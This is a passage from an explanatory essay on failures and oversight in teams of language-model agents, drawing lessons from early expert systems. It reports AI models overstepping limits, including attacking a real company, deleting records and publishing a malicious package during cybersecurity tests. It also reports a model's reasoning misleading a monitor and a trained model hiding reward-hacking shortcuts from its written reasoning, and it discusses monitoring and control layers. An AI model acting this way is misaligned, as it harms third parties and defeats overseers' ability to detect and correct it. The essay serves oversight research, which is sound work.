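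| Discovery | A server lists its tools and describes each in ordinary language | An agent publishes a "card" with its address and a description of its skills |
| Permission | A standard method for authorising access to remote servers, and a recommendation that a person should be able to refuse a tool call | The card states how a caller must prove its identity |

They leave the meaning of the data to the people who write the descriptions. Suppose the factory decides to replace the pump's motor after all, and an agent uses MCP to get the delivery time from a supplier's stock system. The system returns 5. The definition may require only a whole number, so 5 would be valid whether it meant days, working days or weeks.

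Language models have reduced this problem. If a figure is described as "delivery time in working days", a model can convert it, whereas an ABE developer would have had to write the conversion into a wrapper. This depends on the description being present and correct. If no unit is given, a model will often assume a plausible one, and the mistake produces no error message.

The protocols also don't cover reliability. In A2A, the task status "completed" means that the agent has finished, not that the result is correct. An agent's card lists its skills but need not show how often the agent is right. The agent's own provider writes the card, so it is less independent than one of ARCHON's acquaintance models. MCP's specification addresses a similar problem by instructing applications not to trust a tool's hints about its own behaviour, such as a claim that it only reads data, unless they trust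 the server. Even format and permission checks as strict as PatchBoard's would not ensure reliability, because a false claim can pass them.

Responsibility is hardest to settle when the agents belong to different companies. A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their memory, their tools or how they work. Companies have good reasons to want that, but it leaves a supervisor in the same position as an ABE developer with a black box. The factory can log every message its agent exchanges with the supplier's agent, but it cannot see why the supplier's agent answered 5 unless the supplier agrees to share that agent's trace. The motor could arrive four weeks late even if both agents followed the protocol exactly and both companies' logs agree on every message.

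Lockheed led the team that built its version of Pilot's Associate, so when the programs gave conflicting advice, one organisation could look for a remedy across all of them. The factory and its supplier have no such leader, but they can agree in their contract which units to use and how to respond to a failure. They can also name the person who must fix a wrong order, and test the connection with a few orders whose correct outcome they already know.

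## Failures between parts that each work

The factory's motor can arrive four weeks late even though neither company's agent has malfunctioned. In the 1980s, critics of expert systems worried more about brittleness, the tendency of a single program to fail abruptly just outside the conditions it was built for. Joined systems can also be brittle at a seam, the point where one specialist's output becomes another's input. The whole system can then fail even though each part meets its own specification.

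### Brittleness inside a specialist and at a seam

Douglas Lenat made the best-known argument about why expert systems are brittle. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that most people take for granted. He argued that expert systems fail so abruptly on cases outside their rules because they lack this knowledge. In one of his examples, a user describes a rusty old car to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program has no rules for telling a car from a patient, so it diagnoses the car with measles.

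Suppose a hospital connects the diagnosis program to its patient records program. The records program sends an age of 0 when it has no date of birth. The diagnosis program reads this as an age in years and treats the patient as a newborn. Each program works as its own manual describes, so even thorough tests of either one alone would find no fault.

Lenat's remedy would help here only if the diagnosis program received some other clue that the age was missing. If the record of a patient aged 0 listed a job or a driving licence, a program with everyday knowledge might detect the error. If it received only the number 0 and a list of symptoms, it could not infer that the age was missing, even with perfect common sense.

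### Meaning, context and timing

The hospital's problem is a mismatch of meaning. Such mismatches were possible in Hearsay-II, because two specialists could exchange data outside the standard format if they shared only a name for it and the form of its value. Yet Erman and Lesser report very little difficulty with interactions between specialists, even though the team replaced specialists many times. One programmer typically wrote one to four related specialists and could ask a nearby colleague what a value meant, a safeguard that programs from separate organisations lack.

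Mismatched formats are easier to detect. In AgentVerse, a framework for teams of language models, a model first has to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a required form. *MASLab* (2025) analysed AgentVerse's error logs with a small Qwen model and found that format errors caused 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures on a mathematics test and 53 percent on a general knowledge test. These errors are obvious because they stop the system from producing a final answer, whereas the hospital's system would still produce a diagnosis.

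Specialists can also fail together when one has information that another needs and does not pass it on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a supervising agent instructed a second agent to log in to a phone application. The second agent had read the required username format in the documentation but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not request it. Their login attempts failed repeatedly until the task failed.

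Information may also be correct when a specialist reads it and wrong by the time the specialist acts. In Hearsay-II, after a specialist's condition found a suitable phrase, its action waited on the scheduler's list while other specialists kept changing the blackboard. In principle, the action had to check that the phrase was still suitable before it ran, but this was seldom necessary because specialists mostly added hypotheses or checked unchecked ones, and rarely altered something another specialist had relied on.

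Agents that edit shared files constantly change information that other agents are using. If one agent reads a price list and drafts a quotation while another updates the list, the customer may receive an old price even though both agents did their own tasks correctly.

### Distraction

A wrong result can cause further errors by sending other specialists in the wrong direction. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill called this problem distraction and studied it with the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, which they built at the University of Massachusetts in the early 1980s. The testbed simulated a network of computers, called nodes, that tracked vehicles using signals from an array of sensors. Castillo Hern explains that each node was a complete problem solver similar to Hearsay-II, with its own specialists and blackboard, and that the nodes cooperated by sending one another messages.

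Suppose noise near node A resembles a vehicle heading east. A builds a false track, gives it a high rating and sends it to node B, which covers the area to the east. The track goes onto B's blackboard and leads B to post a goal of extending it into B's own area. B then finds specialists that can pursue the goal and schedules them. If the false track has a higher rating than B's own partial tracks, B does this work before it works on tracking a real vehicle.

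B's specialists and scheduler all work properly, yet B spends its time on a vehicle that does not exist. If B's data also contains noise, B may find a few signals that fit the track, extend it and send it back to A. The track then seems to have support from two nodes.

Distraction sometimes only delays the right answer. B may eventually find too little evidence for the track and return to the real vehicle, but it will report that vehicle late. A test that only counts correct answers would miss this delay, which could matter a great deal to someone monitoring traffic.

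The obvious remedy is to send fewer messages, and Edmund Durfee tested ways of doing so on the testbed. According to Castillo Hern's account of this work, a message's value depends on its relevance to the final solution, its timing and how much of the solution it contains. Irrelevant messages increase distraction. Under Durfee's basic policy, a node sent a hypothesis only when it could not improve it further itself. This kept the number of messages low, but nodes tended to hold their hypotheses too long, so Durfee added a time limit. Sending a message early makes it more likely to be wrong, but if a node waits, the recipient may have done the same work by the time the message arrives.

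The researchers could also change how a node responded to the others. Each node had "interest areas", which defined its responsibilities and how it interacted with other nodes, and further settings gave some nodes authority over others. A node that gives little weight to other nodes' results is harder to distract, and it can reach an independent solution that they can compare with their own. But it will also be slow to use their results when they are right.

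Teams of language models can mislead one another in a similar way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose agents worked in sequence. In one case, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A person who read only the forecast could not have told how little evidence supported it.

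### When loose coupling corrects errors

Specialists that respond readily to one another's results can spread errors, but they can also repair them. The best early evidence of such repair is the simulation in which Hearsay-II kept its accuracy after the team turned off the blackboard's locks.

The word specialist in the January 1976 version shows how the repair worked. If the speaker said "today" and the specialist ran when the blackboard contained only the word's first syllable, it posted nothing because the word was incomplete. When the second syllable appeared, that change triggered the specialist again and it posted "today". Specialists usually replaced results based on out-of-date values in the same way.

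Erman and Lesser describe a second kind of repair, in which a specialist with a different view of the problem could often correct a wrong hypothesis, whether the error came from missing locks, noisy data or a mistake in another specialist's theory of speech. They compare this to certain methods for solving differential equations on several processors. Each processor repeatedly improves its estimate for one part of a grid, using its neighbours' estimates. If those estimates are slightly old, the calculation still reaches the right answer but takes more rounds. Some of the time saved by removing the locks therefore goes into repeated work.

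The experiment shows only that missing locks did no harm in the lower part of the system, where a specialist could quickly repeat a small piece of work. The simulated version worked only upwards from the sound and did not include the grammar specialists. Erman and Lesser expected the final version to run in parallel even more effectively, because its specialists depended less closely on one another, but they had not simulated it.

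Lesser and Erman later split the recording as well as the work. In an experiment published in 1980, three copies of Hearsay-II each received a different, overlapping part of a spoken sentence. They had no common blackboard and exchanged only high-level results, such as phrases. No copy had enough sound to recognise the whole sentence, and each could be wrong about its own part, but together they could still find the right interpretation. When the researchers made the simulated connection lose some messages, performance declined gradually.

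The overlap probably helped, because two copies could analyse the same words separately. The grammar gave them another check, since a wrong phrase from one copy would often not fit the phrases from the others. In the general approach, as Castillo Hern describes it, agents exchange partial solutions and eventually converge on a complete one. But convergence is not guaranteed. The vehicle testbed used the same approach, and its nodes could send each other a false track as easily as a true one.

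A system of cooperating specialists corrects itself only if a change reaches every specialist that used the old information, and those specialists can run again. Some independent evidence must support the right answer, and the system must not have already deleted that answer. The work must also continue long enough for corrections to spread, and specialists that receive better evidence must change their results.

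Hearsay-II's design met most of these conditions. It kept competing hypotheses side by side, and it could undo any mistake until the end of the search, when it took its only action in the outside world, the database query. The agent with the old price list could also correct its draft if it learned of the update before it sent the quotation. Once the customer has accepted the old price, running the agent again only produces a second, conflicting quotation.

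### What goes wrong in teams of language models

Cemri and colleagues carried out the best-known study of failures in present-day teams of agents. They collected traces from seven frameworks, in which agents worked on more than 200 tasks such as writing programs and solving math problems. Six expert annotators took part in the analysis, which used a method that social scientists call grounded theory. They read traces, described what had gone wrong and grouped similar descriptions together, rather than starting from a fixed list of faults.

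To test the resulting categories, annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. They scored 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1. The researchers then gave the definitions to a language model to label more traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77, but still fairly good.

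The study identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes. The percentages in the table are shares of all labelled failures, so they do not show how often the systems failed.

| Class | Share (percent) | Most common kinds (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44 | Repeating a completed step (15.7), not recognising when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32 | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2), drifting away from the task (7.4), failing to ask for clarification (6.8) |
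| Verification | 24 | Checking incorrectly (9.1), checking too little or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

Not all of these failures occur between agents. The most common kind in the second class is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen when a single model works alone. Without that kind, the class accounts for about 19 percent of failures. Some kinds in the other classes do occur between agents, such as when a checker approves another agent's faulty program, but an agent can repeat a completed step without a second agent being involved. The failed phone login is a case of withholding information, one of the rarest kinds, which accounts for less than 1 percent of failures.

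Some labels may be rare partly because the failures they describe are hard for annotators to detect. A repeated step is easy to see in a trace, but to notice that an agent withheld information, an annotator has to know that the agent had it and that another agent needed it.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some faults in ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles of a software company's staff. At first it completed 25.0 percent of a set of programming tasks. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that, for example, a junior agent could not end a discussion before its superior was satisfied, and the rate rose to 34.4 percent. In a separate change, they let work go back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that it met the requirements, and the rate reached 40.6 percent.

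These percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the larger improvement is five more successful programs. This suggests that better organisation can help with the same underlying model, but most tasks still failed. The models are also well behind current ones, which probably repeat themselves less and follow instructions better. But a better model may not solve the hospital's problem with the missing age, because the program never receives the necessary information.

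*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this classification mainly covers design faults, such as ambiguous instructions and poorly defined roles, and has to be combined with a separate account of failures that give no warning. It also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed systems, including endless retries and agents that used up their budgets. The shares it quotes for the three classes, 42, 37 and 21 percent, come from an earlier version of the study by Cemri and colleagues. The order of the classes is the same in both versions, but the shares differ by up to five percentage points, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

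*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) focuses on what agents communicate over several rounds of discussion. It allows a failure to have more than one label because several causes often interact. This makes sense for the phone login, where one agent withheld information and the other failed to ask for it.

However, the study examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Hearsay-II shows why the successful ones matter too. When the locks were off, its specialists must sometimes have used out-of-date information, and the system usually recovered. Someone who studied only its failures might blame the old data, without knowing that it was used just as often in successful runs. Finding the part at fault in a particular run is a separate task from classifying failures, and a harder one.

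Designers would benefit most from knowing in advance which failure to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that this may be possible. Its sequential team produced false confidence, and a team whose agents criticised one another suppressed a correct minority view, both as one would expect from how the teams were arranged. In a third team, which sought consensus, the agents settled near the midpoint, a failure that did not match any single category from Cemri and colleagues. Three case studies are a small basis for prediction, but they suggest what a designer should test first.

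### The misconfigured cybersecurity tests

A more serious failure occurred when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic analysed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were actually connected to the internet.

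An outside partner had built all the test environments, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the open internet connection to a misconfiguration inside one of them. Because the fault was in one part, the case does not fit the strict definition of a seam failure. But the danger came from combining instructions to attack a target, which are suitable for an isolated simulation, with an internet connection, which many other tasks need. A program that tried to reach a public website before each exercise could have detected this mismatch.

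One incident also involved a mismatch of meaning. The fictional target in an exercise had a name similar to a real company's, and the instructions had not specified which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company and attacked it in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covered the three known at the time. According to the September assessment, the company initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. It based this view on the models' written reasoning, which regularly referred to the internet as simulated.

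By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because the name matched and the model could reach it. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers reran parts of the attack with added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

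The case of Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers reran the model from several points with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

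In another test, researchers showed the original model's individual tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the evidence had been fairly clear from the start. The original model had received the information it needed to correct its mistake, but it fitted the new data to the conclusion it already had. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, a specialist that ran again recalculated its result from the current data.

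Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. This resembles the false track in the vehicle testbed, where a node accepted a wrong result and directed its own work accordingly. A monitor with separate information about the network connection would have been better able to reject the model's account. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour reliably in tests.

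Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation would not have made the models less reckless. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where it had been given access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration.

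## Oversight in practice: tracing a joint answer and checking it

Anthropic's new monitor would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack even though it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning was wrong about the situation. People who oversee an ensemble can be misled in the same way. Somebody has to find which part caused a failure, and the person in charge has to judge whether an answer is right before anyone relies on it, usually without knowing whether it contains an error. A record can help people trace an error but give them little help in judging an answer. This was true of Mycin, one of the first programs that could explain its conclusions to users.

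### What Mycin's explanations contained

Hearsay-II's support links connected a phrase to the words and sounds that supported it, but they mainly helped programmers. Mycin gave doctors explanations during a consultation. When the program asked a question about the patient, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. If Mycin had asked whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, for example, WHY displayed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already confirmed, and the conclusion the rule would support, such as the family of bacteria responsible. If the doctor typed WHY again, Mycin displayed the rule that needed this conclusion, and so on up to the goal of choosing a treatment.

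HOW worked in the opposite direction. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask how Mycin had reached it and see the rules behind it. The doctor could then ask the same about each condition in those rules, until the chain ended in facts that somebody had typed in. The program could answer because it kept a record of its goals and the rules it had used. The explanations were also faithful, since they showed the same rules that the program had run.

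They left out the reasons for the rules. William Clancey, who worked on the project at Stanford, illustrated this in 1983 with a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program, so HOW could display only the rule. A doctor needs the reason to decide when to break the rule, since stained teeth might be acceptable if the drug would save a child's life.

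Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. The age check came first so that the system wouldn't ask doctors whether a small child was an alcoholic, but in an explanation it looked like any other medical criterion.

Mycin's record was therefore better for locating a faulty rule than for judging a sound rule in an unusual case. It also would not have shown how data was produced before it reached the program. At the hospital whose records system sent an age of 0 when it had no date of birth, a doctor who asked HOW the program had concluded that the patient was a newborn would have reached the entry "age: 0" and nothing further. The doctor would have been looking in the right place, but would still have had to suspect that the number was wrong.

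### Finding the failed step in a team of agents

A team of language models has no rules to display, and its trace is mostly text. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find the mistake in such a trace. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams that tried to answer practical questions with tools such as a web browser. People designed one team, Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the others for particular questions.

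The researchers called a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several such mistakes, they counted the earliest. Three experts on AI agents labelled the failures by hand, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. To check whether an agent had overlooked something on a website, they had to visit the website themselves. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels, and they settled these by discussion.

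GPT-4o then tried to match the experts' labels by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The study's best-known results are the highest scores on each task, 53.5 percent for naming the right agent and 14.2 percent for naming the right step, and they come from two different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, but it found the right step less often than a random guess would.

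*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on the same 184 failures, using newer models. The table compares its method with random guessing and two of the 2025 methods.

| Method | Model | Right agent (percent) | Right step (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 32.1 | 14.2 |
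| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| One step at a time | GLM-5.2 | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |

The first three rows give equal weight to Magentic-One and the generated teams, while the other rows pool all the failures, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. With GLM-5.2, the best of the 2025 methods found the right step in 31.5 percent of cases, so part of the improvement comes from the newer model and much of the rest from the new method.

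DeFA uses a language model to link each step in a run to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then marks the steps that look suspicious, follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent found a table of films at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The links connected these steps, so the model could check how the second agent had used the table. The table ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the second agent had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The right answer was six, and the error was at step 16. A person who read only the final answer could not have known whether the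 search, the comparison or the counting had gone wrong.

Hearsay-II's specialists recorded their links as they worked, whereas DeFA has to infer them afterwards. DeFA still misses the exact step almost half the time, but a supervisor often needs only the right part of the log. DeFA came within three steps of the correct one in 71.7 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for the simplest 2025 method using the same model. Many of these logs have no more than ten steps, so coming that close is fairly easy.

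The three methods did worse on long logs. When Zhang and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o on Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, they almost always missed the exact step that caused the failure. Their results were more useful when combined over many failures. Each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, so a developer could use them to decide which agent to repair first without relying on any single result.

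### What the record has to contain

Part of the difficulty is that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent answers the wrong question, a developer can't tell from such a log whether the agent misread its instructions or another agent gave it bad ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for this reason developers could not reliably trace at least 21 percent of the 184 failures.

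They then collected 220 failures from three other sets of runs, along with each agent's inputs, its tool results and the system's design. Given only the agents' outputs, their best method for reading a fixed record named the right agent in 54 percent of cases and the right step in 17 percent. With the full record, the same method reached 66 and 30 percent. Restarting the system at a suspected step to test a correction raised step accuracy only to 33 percent.

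Tracing also requires a decision about what counts as the cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a checker approves it two steps later. Zhang and colleagues would hold the first agent responsible, because they define the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. Somebody repairing the team should probably know about both mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such ambiguity as normal and allows several expert readings of the same failure.

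Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. After each step, they tested whether the correct actions could still have completed the task. The agent made the task impossible to complete in only 11.1 percent of the failures. Usually it stopped, or handed the customer to a human, while the task was still possible.

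The usual convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is often the last step. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67 and 96 percent of the time without reading anything. A high tracing score can therefore mean very little. This does not explain DeFA's results, because always naming the same position would find the right step in at most about 16 percent of either group of failures from Zhang and colleagues.

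A collection called Who&When Pro does not need a convention. *ReCast* (2026) says the collection's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. DeFA found the right step in 80.3 percent of a sample of 300. But reading the whole log at once also found it in 69.7 percent, so inserted errors are probably easier to find than those agents make themselves.

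### Why a written message is weaker evidence than a link

If a word in Hearsay-II was wrong, every phrase built on it was wrong too, and the links showed which phrases those were. When an agent writes "based on the laboratory report, the liquid has thickened", the sentence resembles such a link, but the agent may have reached its conclusion in some other way. The message is the agent's own description of its work, written separately, and may be incomplete or inaccurate.

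In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested how much answers depend on written reasoning by inserting errors into the reasoning for mathematics problems and having 13 models finish the work. An arithmetic error reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 percent, but larger models lost much less. Unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by at most 6 percent, even in the smallest models. When a large model gives the right answer after a wrong step, it may have noticed the mistake, or it may not have relied on that step. A reader often can't tell which from the text, and so can't be sure that the written steps produced the answer.

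Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

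The 61 percent measures the frequency of words associated with shortcuts, so someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent during the same run, according to a passage from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. If that increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

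The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

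The same pressure could affect a team of agents in a less obvious way. If developers reward a team whenever its checking model approves a result, they encourage any agent whose messages the checker reads to write messages that win approval, even if they are inaccurate. Those messages would then be less reliable evidence for developers who also use them to trace failures.

A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch shortcuts far better than one that sees only its actions and outputs. It also found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, in this way. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took. An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that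 there is no problem.

A developer can test whether a message influenced a result by rerunning the later agent without that message, much as CMU's researchers removed specialists from Hearsay-II. If the answer stays the same over several runs, the message probably mattered little. Rerunning the agent takes extra computation and is safe only where its actions have no lasting effects. A log of tool results is easier to use, because it shows the table of films as it came from the website, not as an agent described it.

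### What happens when a person relies on the system

Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied the person's side of the problem in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987). They recorded technicians diagnosing faults in an electromechanical device with the help of an expert system. The program chose each test, and the technician carried it out and reported the result. Its designers had assumed that the expertise was in the machine, so they gave the technician only the job of gathering data.

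The work often did not follow this path. Some instructions left out details that the technician had to supply, and some faults lay outside the program's knowledge. If a technician misread an instruction or entered a wrong result, the program went on reasoning from the error. Technicians who passively followed the instructions tended to reach dead ends along with the program, while those who formed their own idea of the fault could notice that the questions no longer made sense and bring the program back on course.

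The program needed an active user, but its design gave the user little information to work with. A technician who sees only the next instruction has trouble telling a clever test from a pointless one. Mycin's WHY command would have helped, since it linked each question to a goal that the user could compare with the facts.

Giving people an answer to check has its own risks. Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton studied these in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), in which airline pilots and dispatchers used different versions of a planning program to reroute flights around bad weather. In one version, people sketched a new route and the program calculated its consequences, such as fuel use. In another, they could also set limits, such as the amount of turbulence they would accept, and have the program find a route. A third version had the same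 tools and also suggested a route at the start.

In some situations, the suggested route was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain, while a careful planner would have left a margin in case the storms moved. People who received the suggestion at the start were more likely to choose a poor route than people who only sketched routes, even though they had the same weather data and could have sketched an alternative. The early suggestion seems to have influenced which information they looked at and how they interpreted it, so their judgment of the route was no longer independent.

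These professionals were experienced and understood what they were deciding on, so even an expert at the end of the process may not catch everything the system gets wrong. The timing of the suggestion mattered, and designers can usually change the order in which information appears even when they can't improve the program.

Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested how people oversee language model agents in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). The agents helped 248 participants with six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much participants could intervene in the plan and its execution. Agents worked well when the plan was good and people got involved in the execution where needed. But people too easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible.

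This resembles the flight-planning result, although the participants were doing everyday tasks rather than professional work. Approving a plan is a popular form of oversight because it is quick and happens before the agent acts. It gives little protection against a factual error that does not appear in the plan, such as a wrong travel date in the agent's source.

A person who intervenes can also make things worse. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind benchmark in which the model received plausible but wrong advice with its tasks. Its pass rate on a test of command-line work fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. If a supervisor guesses the cause of a problem and passes that on as an instruction, the agents may well follow it. It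 is safer to tell them what looks wrong and what result is required, and to let them investigate the cause.

### Choosing which runs a person examines

People can examine only a small part of what an ensemble does. At 27 minutes per failure, one reviewer could trace about 17 failures in an eight-hour day. Someone must first find out which runs failed, which is difficult when an agent stops early and reports that it has finished.

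Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector for such cases that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. They set it to raise a false alarm on 10 percent of good runs. If 50 out of 1,000 runs had failed, the detector would flag about 95 good runs and about 30 failures, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. If only ten runs had failed, that share would fall to about 6 percent.

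Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace the reviewer. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores will find failures faster than one who picks runs at random. But in the first example, about 20 failures would raise no alarm, and a reviewer who opens only flagged runs would miss them. Alarms should also be kept in the permanent record, since anyone who can quietly delete an alarm can hide a failure.

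A language model that reads the transcript isn't necessarily a better detector. In the same study, a Mistral model judging whether each run had succeeded labeled 99 percent of them failures. Success depended on what was in the airline's or shop's database, and the transcript did not establish that. Checking the database directly would have been simpler and more reliable.

### How Anthropic supervised a thousand agents

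The proof experiment that Martin describes shows current practice at a scale where people cannot follow the work. Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. The new one was a seventh as long, but that is still almost two million lines, so its supervisors had to rely on several controls that work at different times.

One of these was in place before the agents started. Each agent's virtual machine could reach the outside only through a gateway, which forwarded its requests to the language model, the code repository and the database. This limits the harm an agent can do even if nobody understands its intentions.

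Martin writes that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents. The classifier, which examines each command before it runs, may pass one that is harmless by itself but harmful as part of a series. The offline monitor can examine the whole series, but too late to prevent it. The grader can reject a false proof, but it can't detect what else an agent did while writing a correct one. Isolation protects against all of these failures if it works, but the cybersecurity incidents showed the danger of assuming that it works without checking.

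The list of statements to prove may be the most useful feature for a supervisor. Apart from the theorem itself, these were intermediate milestones that Anthropic had chosen in advance and that Lean could check. A person could follow the team's progress by seeing which milestones were proved, without reading the agents' messages to each other. The list still left the agents free to organise the work themselves.

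Few other jobs have milestones this good. A market report might have the milestone "sales figures collected", but somebody still has to decide whether the figures are the right ones. Designers can still choose intermediate results that are easy to compare with a source, and ask for them in a fixed form.

### What a supervisor should see, and when

Before the work starts, a supervisor should see the few results that the whole answer will depend on and how somebody will check each one. A fluent plan is a poor substitute, because people easily trusted plausible plans. For the factory with the broken pump, these results might be the temperature of the liquid, its thickness and the condition of the motor, with two sources for each where possible.

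Most intermediate results can go into the record without interrupting anyone. The supervisor should see a result immediately if many later steps depend on it, if it conflicts with another source, or if a specialist has changed its answer after reading the others'. The original tool output should appear next to the agent's use of it. A person who saw the table of films beside the agent's top ten could have found the mistake in about a minute, without reading the other steps.

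An action that nobody can undo should wait for a supervisor's approval. The request should include the action, the evidence for it and any dissent, because a supervisor who sees only "order new motor" can do little more than trust the system. A classifier or fixed rules should handle harmless steps, because asking for approval of every one would use up the attention the supervisor needs for dangerous steps.

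When the final answer depends on judgement, the system should show the evidence before its recommendation. The factory's manager would see that the temperature sensor and the laboratory sample disagree, write down a provisional view, and only then read that two of the three specialists diagnosed a motor fault. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, so it makes sense mainly for expensive or unusual decisions. For routine decisions, the system can show its recommendation straight away if people regularly check a sample of past cases by looking at the evidence first.

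After the specialists finish, reviewers should examine the runs that a monitor ranks as most suspicious and a random selection of the rest, including answers on which all the specialists agreed. Only the random selection gives a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong without anyone noticing. For both groups, reviewers need each specialist's inputs and outputs, along with the original tool results.

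## How language models differ from the early specialists

The researchers who built Hearsay-II and Mycin worked with programs that people had written line by line. Anyone who uses their findings to supervise language models needs a reason to think that the findings still apply. The obvious reason is a short argument:

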